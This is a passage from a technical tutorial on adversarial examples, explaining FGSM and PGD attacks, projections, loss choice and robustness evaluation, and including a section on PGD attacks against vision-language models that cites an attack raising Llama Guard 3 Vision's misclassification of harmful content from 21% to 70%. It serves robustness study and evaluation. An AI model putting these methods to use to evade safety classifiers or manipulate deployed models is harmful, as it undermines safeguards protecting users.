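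For logistic regression, the loss depends on the input only through a linear score, so FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the L∞ budget. A model that distinguished "3" from "7" with 1.6% error had 99% error on inputs perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Several other results fit the linear explanation. The RBF network, whose response fades with distance from its stored centres, made many mistakes but with almost no confidence. On one MNIST digit, the maxout network's logits changed in nearly straight lines as ε grew, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, since an attack on the whole group still caused 91.1% error. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%.

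The explanation also covers transfer. If different networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, one perturbation should mislead them in the same way. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network both misclassified one, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

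### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score w·x grows with the number of pixels, as does the attacker's change to it. If the ratio between the two stays constant, extra dimensions do not make the model easier to fool. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear SVM on each version. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified required perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the perturbations were equally visible.

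They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. An attacker could change its answer only by shifting the right half past mid-grey, which anyone would notice.

High dimension alone is therefore not enough to change the label. The score in the MNIST calculation still moves by 3.92, but the effect of that shift depends on how large the scores of ordinary images are.

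Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data because it has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose x₁ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always within 0.01 of zero. The classifiers x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both label all the data correctly, so they have the same test accuracy. But the point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the first boundary and only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second. In their SVM experiments, weaker regularisation allowed more tilting and produced stronger adversarial examples, which they regard as a symptom of overfitting.

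### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In the tilting example, x₂ carries no information about the class, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns attackers exploit often do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data, but an attacker can make its average negative. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

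To test the idea, they perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it a chosen class t, and then relabelled the image as t. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
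|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, t fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because the visible content of those images consistently pointed to the wrong class. The networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also applies to ordinary photographs.

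On this account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Of five architectures, those that learned more from the perturbed images were also more vulnerable to examples made for the original network. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit such features.

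### What later work found

The central experiment has held up. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an exchange in the journal *Distill* in which initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the results. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

Crawford and colleagues also measured how many adversarial examples rely on shared features. They checked whether each perturbation changed the average output of four other networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If that average barely changed, they called the example a bug, meaning a blind spot of one network. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The feature account therefore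 fits most attacks at the customary budget of 8/255 but leaves many at smaller budgets unexplained.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has replicated less well. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a robust network, and reported that ordinary training on these images gave a robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the resulting model kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard model. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the directly trained robust network kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new model had gone back to using non-robust features.

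How useful non-robust features are also depends on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on these features using ordinary labelled training and three methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy obtained from natural images, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues see non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a training method.

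A newer hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that this may be the main cause, based on evidence from toy models and one image classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is a sufficient but not a necessary cause. In small linear networks, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the best L2 step calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). Some match was to be expected, because in a linear network that step is the gradient of the difference between two logits. More informatively,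 the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. Elimadi designed 70 of the 100 features in a toy model to be non-robust, and the model dropped exactly those 70 when trained on adversarial examples. They were 30 times weaker than the rest, so features in real networks may not separate as cleanly.

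Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimate that the inputs a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 20 or fewer. A region that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and no explanation of adversarial examples is yet generally accepted.

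### Where one step fails

If the loss were linear within the L∞ budget, no attack could increase it more than FGSM. But in a deep network, the gradient at x is reliable only near x. Brightening a pixel may raise the loss at first but lower it farther from x, and the loss can peak and fall again before the step ends. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves almost every pixel by the full ε, so it tries only one point at the edge of the budget.

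A larger budget cannot lower the true worst-case loss, but it can make FGSM less effective. A longer step may also achieve little. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports measurements by Kurakin and colleagues in which the error rate on ImageNet under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε went from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. An attacker can try several step lengths along the same line, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that this may still miss the smallest perturbation, which can lie in another direction.

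The gradient at the original image can also be misleading. *Adversarial Examples* describes networks trained on FGSM images that, because of gradient masking, resisted white-box FGSM better than they resisted black-box attacks. One remedy, RAND-FGSM, takes a small random step first, then computes the gradient at the new point.

FGSM can be useful for more than its speed. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that, on ImageNet, single-step examples transfer to other models more often than examples made with repeated steps of the same total size. But an attacker usually does better against the model that supplies the gradient by taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

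## Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with several shorter ones. Together, these steps can exceed the budget, so the attacker needs a projection to bring the image back within it.

### The algorithm

An attacker with an image x and its correct label y chooses a norm, a perturbation budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T. The procedure is then:

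1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient g at the current point x'.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss most under the chosen norm. For L∞ this step is α·sign(g), and for L2 it is α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. If x' is now outside the budget, project it onto the budget by moving it to the nearest point inside.
5. Clip pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
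6. Compute the loss at the new point, and keep a copy of the point if its loss is the highest so far.
7. Repeat from step 2 until T steps are complete, then return the copy.

For an L∞ budget, papers usually compress steps 2 to 5 into one line, where Π stands for the projection and the clipping together:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y)) )

For a targeted attack, the sign and the label change as they do in FGSM. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 40-step attack takes about 40 times as much computation as FGSM.

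Many descriptions leave out step 6 and return the last point, but a step can lower the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and peaks when that pixel has changed by 0.3. An attacker who starts from zero with steps of 0.2 moves to 0.2, then 0.4, and keeps alternating between them. If the loss is higher at 0.2, an attack that ends at 0.4 returns the worse point. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) therefore proposes a version of PGD that keeps the best point found. An attacker who only wants a wrong label should also check the label at every step, because the point with the highest loss is not always misclassified.

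### Why the name says "descent"

PGD raises the loss, so "ascent" would describe it better. It is called "descent" because optimisation problems are conventionally stated as minimisation, and maximising L is the same as minimising −L. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes repeated FGSM as essentially PGD "on the negative loss function". The name is literally correct for the 2013 attack, which lowers the classifier's score g, and for targeted attacks, which lower the loss for the desired label.

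The word "gradient" is also slightly loose for the L∞ version, which uses only the gradient's signs. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) compare this sign step with the textbook projected gradient step, which adds α·g. If one pixel's gradient is a hundred times larger than another's, the textbook step moves it a hundred times as far, while the sign step moves both by α. Tao and colleagues show that the sign step amounts to a textbook step with a separate step size for each pixel, α/|gᵢ|.

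On convex problems, which have no poor local optima, the textbook method converges if the step sizes are suitable, but sign steps may not converge. The alternation between 0.2 and 0.4 is a simple example. The sign step stays at 0.2, whereas the textbook step would shrink as the slope flattened near a smooth peak. For a deep network, neither method is guaranteed to find the highest loss within the budget.

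### A worked example

Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, and let the classifier's margin be

m = 0.1 − 0.5a − 0.3b + 2ab

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which rises whenever m falls. The classifier labels the original image correctly, because m = 0.1 at (0, 0). The L∞ budget is 0.5, so the allowed region is a square with corners at (±0.5, ±0.5). The slopes of m are

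∂m/∂a = −0.5 + 2b and ∂m/∂b = −0.3 + 2a

Both slopes are negative at the start, so raising either pixel lowers the margin at first. FGSM therefore raises both by 0.5 and lands on (0.5, 0.5), where the term 2ab outweighs the others. The margin there is 0.2, so the label is still correct, and the loss has fallen from 0.64 to 0.60 when the attack was meant to raise it.

PGD with a step of 0.2 starts in the same direction but computes the slopes again at each point:

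| Step | Slopes of m before the step | Point before projection | Point after projection | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | (−0.5, −0.3) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 2 | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.2) | −0.29 | 0.85 |
| 4 | (−0.9, 0.7) | (0.7, −0.4) | (0.5, −0.4) | −0.43 | 0.93 |
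| 5 | (−1.3, 0.7) | (0.7, −0.6) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.97 |

After one step the slope for b has changed sign, so the attacker starts lowering b instead of raising it. The predicted label becomes wrong at step 2, and the remaining steps increase the model's confidence in that wrong label. A sixth step would end at (0.5, −0.5) again after projection.

With either pixel fixed, the margin m is linear in the other, so its lowest value in the square is at a corner. The margins at the four corners are 0.2, −0.5, −0.3 and 1.0, so no point in the square is worse for the classifier than the corner with margin −0.5.

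A different start can give a worse result. From (−0.3, 0.3), where m is −0.02, one step and a projection give (−0.5, 0.5), where m is −0.3 and the loss is 0.85. Every further step points out of the square, and the projection returns the point to the same corner. With much smaller steps, about 40% of random starting points in the square lead to this corner, and five random starts would all miss the better corner about 1% of the time.

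Here both corners give a wrong label, so the starting point affects only the model's confidence in that label. If the original margin were 0.45 instead of 0.1, the slopes and the paths would be the same, but the margins at the two corners would be −0.15 and 0.05. An evaluator whose only run ended at the second corner would then wrongly count the image as robust.

### Projecting onto the budget

Projection moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point within it, measured by Euclidean distance whichever norm defines the budget. It leaves a point already inside the budget where it is, as with (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0) in the example. Xu and colleagues write that the clipping function projects its argument "to the surface" of the allowed region, but this is true only of points that have left the region. If projection moved every point to the surface, the attacker could never follow the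 loss through the interior.

Each of the common norms has its own rule, applied here to the perturbation δ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1):

| Budget | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.2 | Clip each change to between −ε and ε | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) |
| L2 of 0.3 | If ‖δ‖₂ is above ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ | about (0.25, −0.15, 0.05) |
| L1 of 0.4 | If ‖δ‖₁ is above ε, shrink every change towards zero by the same amount λ, stopping at zero | (0.3, −0.1, 0) |

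When δ exceeds the L1 budget, the projection shrinks every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ chosen to bring the total size of the changes to ε. *Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* (2007), a paper on signal recovery, shows that this method, known as soft thresholding, is the exact projection. Rescaling δ, as for L2, would also give a point within the budget, but not the nearest one. For example, if δ is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and ε is 0.4, soft thresholding with λ = 0.2 gives (0.3, −0.1, 0), which is a distance of 0.30 from δ, whereas rescaling moves δ a distance of 0.33.

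To find λ, the attacker sorts the absolute changes from largest to smallest. If only the k largest stay nonzero, λ must be their sum minus ε, divided by k. The correct k is the largest one for which the k-th change is above the λ computed from that k. In the example, the candidates for λ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.167. The third change, 0.1, is below 0.167, so two changes stay nonzero and λ is 0.2. For d features, the sorting method takes time proportional to d log d at worst, according to *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020), so projecting even a large image takes little computation.

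Most other distances have no such formula, so standard PGD cannot handle a budget measured with them. One example is LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed by a neural network. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) instead uses a general-purpose solver for constrained problems, which only requires the distance to be differentiable almost everywhere.

### Staying within the pixel range as well

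The altered image must satisfy both the budget and the valid pixel range, so the ideal projection would find the nearest point that satisfies both. Steps 4 and 5 apply the two limits one after the other, which gives the same result only for some norms.

With an L∞ budget, the limit on the perturbation and the limit on valid pixel values both apply to each pixel separately, so the change δᵢ must lie between max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the two ranges in either order gives the exact joint projection. For instance, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel that starts at 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255, and if a step takes it to 262, clipping brings it back to 255.

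For L2, the order of rescaling and clipping matters because the pixels share one budget, so a smaller change to one leaves room for a larger change to another. If the attacker rescales the perturbation before clipping, the clipping shrinks some changes without redistributing the freed budget to other pixels.

Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5), the L2 budget is 0.5 and the proposed change is (0.6, 0.8). Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 and the second by 0.5.

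| Method | Change | L2 length | Distance from the proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget first, then pixel range | (0.100, 0.400) | 0.41 | 0.640 |
| Pixel range first, then budget | (0.098, 0.490) | 0.50 | 0.590 |
| Exact joint projection | (0.100, 0.490) | 0.50 | 0.588 |

Clipping last leaves almost a fifth of the budget unused. Clipping first comes very close to the exact answer, and Liang and colleagues found it a much better approximation in practice. AutoAttack, a widely used package of automated attacks, clips first for this reason. Both orders always produce an allowed image, so choosing the worse one weakens the attack but doesn't invalidate its results.

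Clipping after projection wastes the most budget under L1, where budgets are large compared with the most one pixel can change. Croce and Hein use an L1 budget of 12 for small colour images, although no single value can change by more than 1. In the earlier example, δ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and the budget ε is 0.4. If the pixels start at (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), projecting onto the budget gives (0.3, −0.1, 0), and clipping reduces this to (0.1, −0.1, 0), which uses only half the budget. The exact joint projection is (0.1, −0.25, 0.05). It shrinks every change by the same amount λ, as before, but caps each one at the room left in its pixel and chooses λ so that the sizes of the capped changes add up to ε, which gives λ = 0.05 here.

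Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never leaves the perturbation larger than the exact method does, and usually leaves it smaller. The attacker therefore can't reach part of the allowed region. Two earlier L1 versions of PGD had this fault. In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the exact projection improved the earlier versions slightly and Croce and Hein's own attack considerably. The exact projection takes about as long to compute as the L1 projection alone.

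Because pixels must stay within a fixed range, the best L1 step also changes more values, as each one soon reaches its limit. Croce and Hein calculate that the best step changes more than 24 values on average for an image with random pixel values and a budget of 12.

### From the basic iterative method to PGD

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) turned FGSM into a repeated attack called the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, changes each pixel by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale at every step, and clips the result to the L∞ budget ε and the pixel range. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 for a budget of 8. They chose this number by rule of thumb, so that the image could reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation.

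In a test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the Inception v3 network, the iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at perturbation budgets (ε) below 48. Its perturbations were also finer, but it stopped improving at larger budgets. FGSM gained little from larger budgets until ε exceeded 32, and it brought accuracy close to zero only at 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either.

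Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version. ImageNet contains many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network misclassify one breed of sled dog as another. They therefore targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for each image, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. This version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

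The fineness of iterative perturbations can be a drawback. One study tested whether adversarial images still work after someone prints them and photographs the printout with a phone. Many did, but Xu and colleagues note that FGSM images survived the process better than iterative ones.

Mądry and colleagues added random starting points and took the name PGD from the optimisation literature. The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues takes the same kind of step as PGD when it uses an L2 budget and no density term.

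| | 2013 attack | Basic iterative method | PGD of Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lower the score g, with an optional density term | Raise the cross-entropy loss | Raise the cross-entropy loss |
| Step | Gradient scaled to unit length, times t | Sign of the gradient, times 1 grey level | Sign of the gradient, times α |
| Start | Original sample | Original image | Random point within the budget |
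| End | When the objective almost stops falling | After a set number of steps | After a set number of steps, or when the loss levels off |

Papers use these names inconsistently. Many call any of these procedures PGD, and others call the basic iterative method I-FGSM. Tao and colleagues describe a form of I-FGSM that takes T steps of size ε/T. These steps cannot exceed the budget ε, so the method needs no projection to stay within it. PGD needs the projection because its random start may already be near the edge of the budget.

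### What happens when PGD starts from many places

The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of its input, so researchers had expected PGD to get stuck at poor local maxima, as it did at (−0.5, 0.5) in the example. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and others on adversarial examples.

They first ran PGD 20 times on the same image from random points within the L∞ budget. The loss rose in a similar way each time and levelled off after a few steps. They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range. The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

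The runs ended at different maxima, about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, random points are about 1.4 apart in L2 distance, while opposite corners of the allowed region are about 3.5 apart. An image therefore seems to have a great many distinct adversarial examples with nearly equal loss.

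Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of maxima. It dipped in the middle but remained well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image. In the small example, the loss also dips between the maxima, from 0.97 at one and 0.85 at the other to 0.64 halfway between them. The perturbation (−0.5, 0.5) also points slightly against the initial gradient, so no attack that relied on that gradient alone would find it.

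In the example, by contrast, the two maxima have clearly unequal losses. With thousands of pixels, there may be so many ways to combine small changes that most runs reach about the same loss, but this explanation is a guess. The experiments show the pattern for ten images and a few networks.

### Does PGD stand for all first-order attacks?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that no first-order attack would find much higher losses than PGD does. A first-order attack uses gradients of the loss but no higher derivatives. If they were right, a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. Since nearly all optimisation in machine learning is first-order, they thought this would include every attack then in use. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no adversary with realistic computing power can break it.

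They conceded that isolated points with much higher losses might exist, but argued that 100,000 restarts would probably have found any that first-order methods could find. However, all the restarts used the same algorithm and loss function, so their agreement shows only that PGD's result depends little on where it starts. A different first-order attack might still do better. Similar losses also don't imply the same label, since a small difference in loss can determine whether an image near the boundary counts as robust.

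Mądry and colleagues' own results on MNIST show how much this can matter. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained network with an L∞ budget of 0.3:

| Steps per run | 1 random start | 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The strongest of these attacks caused errors on 10.7% of the images. The weakest, a single 40-step run, caused errors on 6.8%, so it missed more than a third of the vulnerable images. Attacks with a different loss function, taken from Carlini and Wagner, did no better than PGD, which supports the conjecture. With 40 steps from one start, they caused errors on about 6% of the images.

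The conjecture held up less well on networks with other defences. Logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of images, such as an image and its adversarial version. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reports that two such methods distort the loss surface, so PGD with its default settings often fails to find adversarial examples that exist. PGD found them with many random restarts and a systematic search over its settings. The starting point matters a great deal on such a surface, unlike in the restart experiments.

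A related defence penalises large logits. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 networks relying on this defence alone fell to zero accuracy under a targeted version of PGD with a loss based on differences between logits. The paper describes the defence as effective against untargeted attacks. The targeted and untargeted attacks were both first-order, adjusted their step sizes automatically and used five restarts, but the networks appeared robust only under the untargeted one.

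Croce and Hein provide a third counterexample, this time for L1 budgets. Their improved attack is also a form of PGD, with the exact projection and a step that adapts as the attack proceeds. They used it to show that earlier work had overestimated the L1 robustness of several defences.

The attacks that succeeded in these cases were all variants of PGD, so the cases are compatible with a weaker claim, that for any given network some version of PGD does about as well as any first-order attack can. That claim is hard to use because an evaluator cannot tell from a failed attack whether a better version exists. Standard PGD stops after a set number of steps and gives no measure of how good its answer is. Liang and colleagues ran AutoAttack's version of PGD for more steps than usual on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet images. The step with the highest loss varied widely between images and often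 came after AutoAttack's default limit. Their own solver estimates how close it is to a local maximum, so an evaluator can identify unfinished runs but still cannot rule out a higher maximum elsewhere.

Robustness to PGD is thus evidence about the version of PGD the evaluator ran. This evidence is stronger for normally and adversarially trained networks, where Mądry and colleagues observed the clustering, than for networks with a defence that changes the shape of the loss.

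### PGD against open vision-language models

PGD works on any model that passes gradients back to its input, including models that answer questions about pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two such models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They left the question unchanged and used untargeted PGD to alter the picture, raising the loss on the model's text output. They tested the attack on 500 questions from VQA v2, a collection of photographs with questions and human answers.

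| L∞ budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that both models can be attacked through images, and that Llama 3.2 Vision loses less accuracy than LLaVA, particularly at large budgets. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second, because Llama 3.2 Vision answered only 42.8% of the questions correctly before any attack. It therefore had less accuracy to lose than if it had started at the 75.2% Meta reports on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to details of their set-up, such as the format of the prompts.

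The results at larger budgets also suggest that the attack was weak. Accuracy under the worst perturbation cannot rise with the budget, yet the measured accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. Sampling error, which Fox and colleagues put at 3 to 4 percentage points, may explain much of this rise, but it does not explain why a budget 16 times larger failed to lower accuracy further.

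LLaVA's accuracy fell steadily, but less than one would expect. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey. A budget of 128/255 is just enough for this, and 255/255 allows any picture. LLaVA still scored 67.4% and 51.4% at these budgets. Some questions are easy to guess without the picture, and the lenient scoring accepted any answer that contained a human answer or formed part of one. Even so, the attack probably missed much more damaging images, since it used only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

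Other PGD attacks on models of this kind have been far more effective. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Bailey and others used targeted PGD to make a version of LLaVA produce chosen outputs, with success rates above 80% and budgets between 1/255 and 64/255. Fox and colleagues also cite tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's model for detecting harmful content. PGD with a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

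## Choosing the loss, step size, starting points and number of steps

The number of steps and starts changed Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results by about four percentage points, and poor settings can cause much larger errors. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked 49 defended models with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks. For all but one model, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. They identify the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two settings that can make PGD fail.

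### The loss

Three losses are common. Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits:

Cross-entropy: log(Σₖ exp(zₖ)) − z_y

Margin loss: (highest logit among the wrong classes) − z_y

Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): margin loss / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Cross-entropy is the default loss because training already uses it, but it can fail when the model is very confident. With two classes, its gradient is q(∇z_other − ∇z_y), where q is the wrong class's probability. If the true class's logit is larger by Δ, then q = 1/(1 + e^Δ). The table shows how the two parts of this gradient behave in 32-bit arithmetic.

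| Logit gap | Exact value of q | Computed weight on ∇z_y | Computed weight on ∇z_other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so the factor of 0.0067 does not affect it. In exact arithmetic, even a gap of 110 would leave the step unchanged. But the software computes the weight on ∇z_y as the true class's probability minus 1, and beyond a gap of about 17 that probability rounds to exactly 1. At a gap of 50, the weight is therefore zero and the step follows only the other class's logit. Beyond about 104, q is too small for a 32-bit number and the whole gradient becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image does not change at that step or any later one. In 16-bit arithmetic, the whole gradient is already zero at a gap of 50.

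*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports both partial and complete saturation in classifiers that read marks on scanned ballots. The study ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each model had labelled correctly. A small convolutional network gave the filled bubbles a probability of 1.0 for the correct class and 0.0 for the wrong one, and the first gradient was zero for all 500. For the empty bubbles, the wrong class's probability averaged 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a gap of about 48 between the two logits, and none of the first gradients was zero. On a larger network, ResNet-20, the first gradient was zero for all 1,000 images.

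An evaluator can detect the problem by counting zeros in the gradient, or by dividing all the logits by a positive constant and repeating the attack. Division doesn't change the model's predictions, so a drop in robust accuracy means that the first attack failed for numerical reasons. Croce and Hein divided the logits of a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost entirely zero, and PGD became much more effective. Without division, their cross-entropy attack left the model with 79.7% robust accuracy, while an attack using a form of DLR left it with 41.2%.

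The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner used in their minimal-perturbation attack, has no exponentials. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong, so it never ranks a correctly labelled point above a mislabelled one, which cross-entropy can do. DLR has the same sign as the margin loss and also stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number. The table shows the three losses for the earlier pig example, for the same logits multiplied by 100, and for the altered picture.

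| Logits for pig, airliner and cat | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 300, 100, 0 | about 0 | −200 | −0.67 |
| 1.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.40 |

The denominator of DLR also rewards the attacker for raising the score of one incorrect class above the other incorrect classes, which helps to change the label. DLR requires at least three classes, but the ballot classifiers had only two, so the study used a modified version.

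Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The table gives average robust accuracy, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. Auto-PGD is their version of PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. The margin loss and DLR were close on average, but on individual models the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy did best against randomised defences, whose output for the same image can vary. Maximising it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the predicted label has changed, so the image is more likely to stay misclassified when the model draws new random numbers.

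Another remedy is to keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits at every step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, describe a loss called MIFPE that divides the logits by the gap between the top two, treating the gap as a constant when computing the gradient. The rescaled gap is always 1, so with two classes q is 0.27. Their version, T-MIFPE, sets the rescaled gap to the value that minimises a bound on the relative rounding error, about 1.28 for two classes. They report that it produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Unlike the margin loss and DLR, T-MIFPE uses every logit.

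### Step size and number of steps

Starting from the original image, T steps of size α can reach the edge of an L∞ budget of ε only if Tα is at least ε. A random start may put a pixel near one end of its allowed range, and the steps must then total nearly 2ε to reach the other end. For a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, that means 8 steps from the original image and up to 16 from a random start.

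An attacker should allow more than this minimum, because a pixel may change direction. The ballot study used 20 steps of 0.00155 with a budget of 0.031, so the steps added up to exactly ε. Starting from the original image, a pixel that reversed even once could not reach the edge of the budget.

Plotting the loss against the step number reveals most bad choices. If the loss is still rising at the end, the steps are too small or too few. If it alternately rises and falls while the best value stays the same, the steps are too large, as in the earlier one-pixel example. A step of 2ε, an extreme case, sends every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack tests only the corners of the budget.

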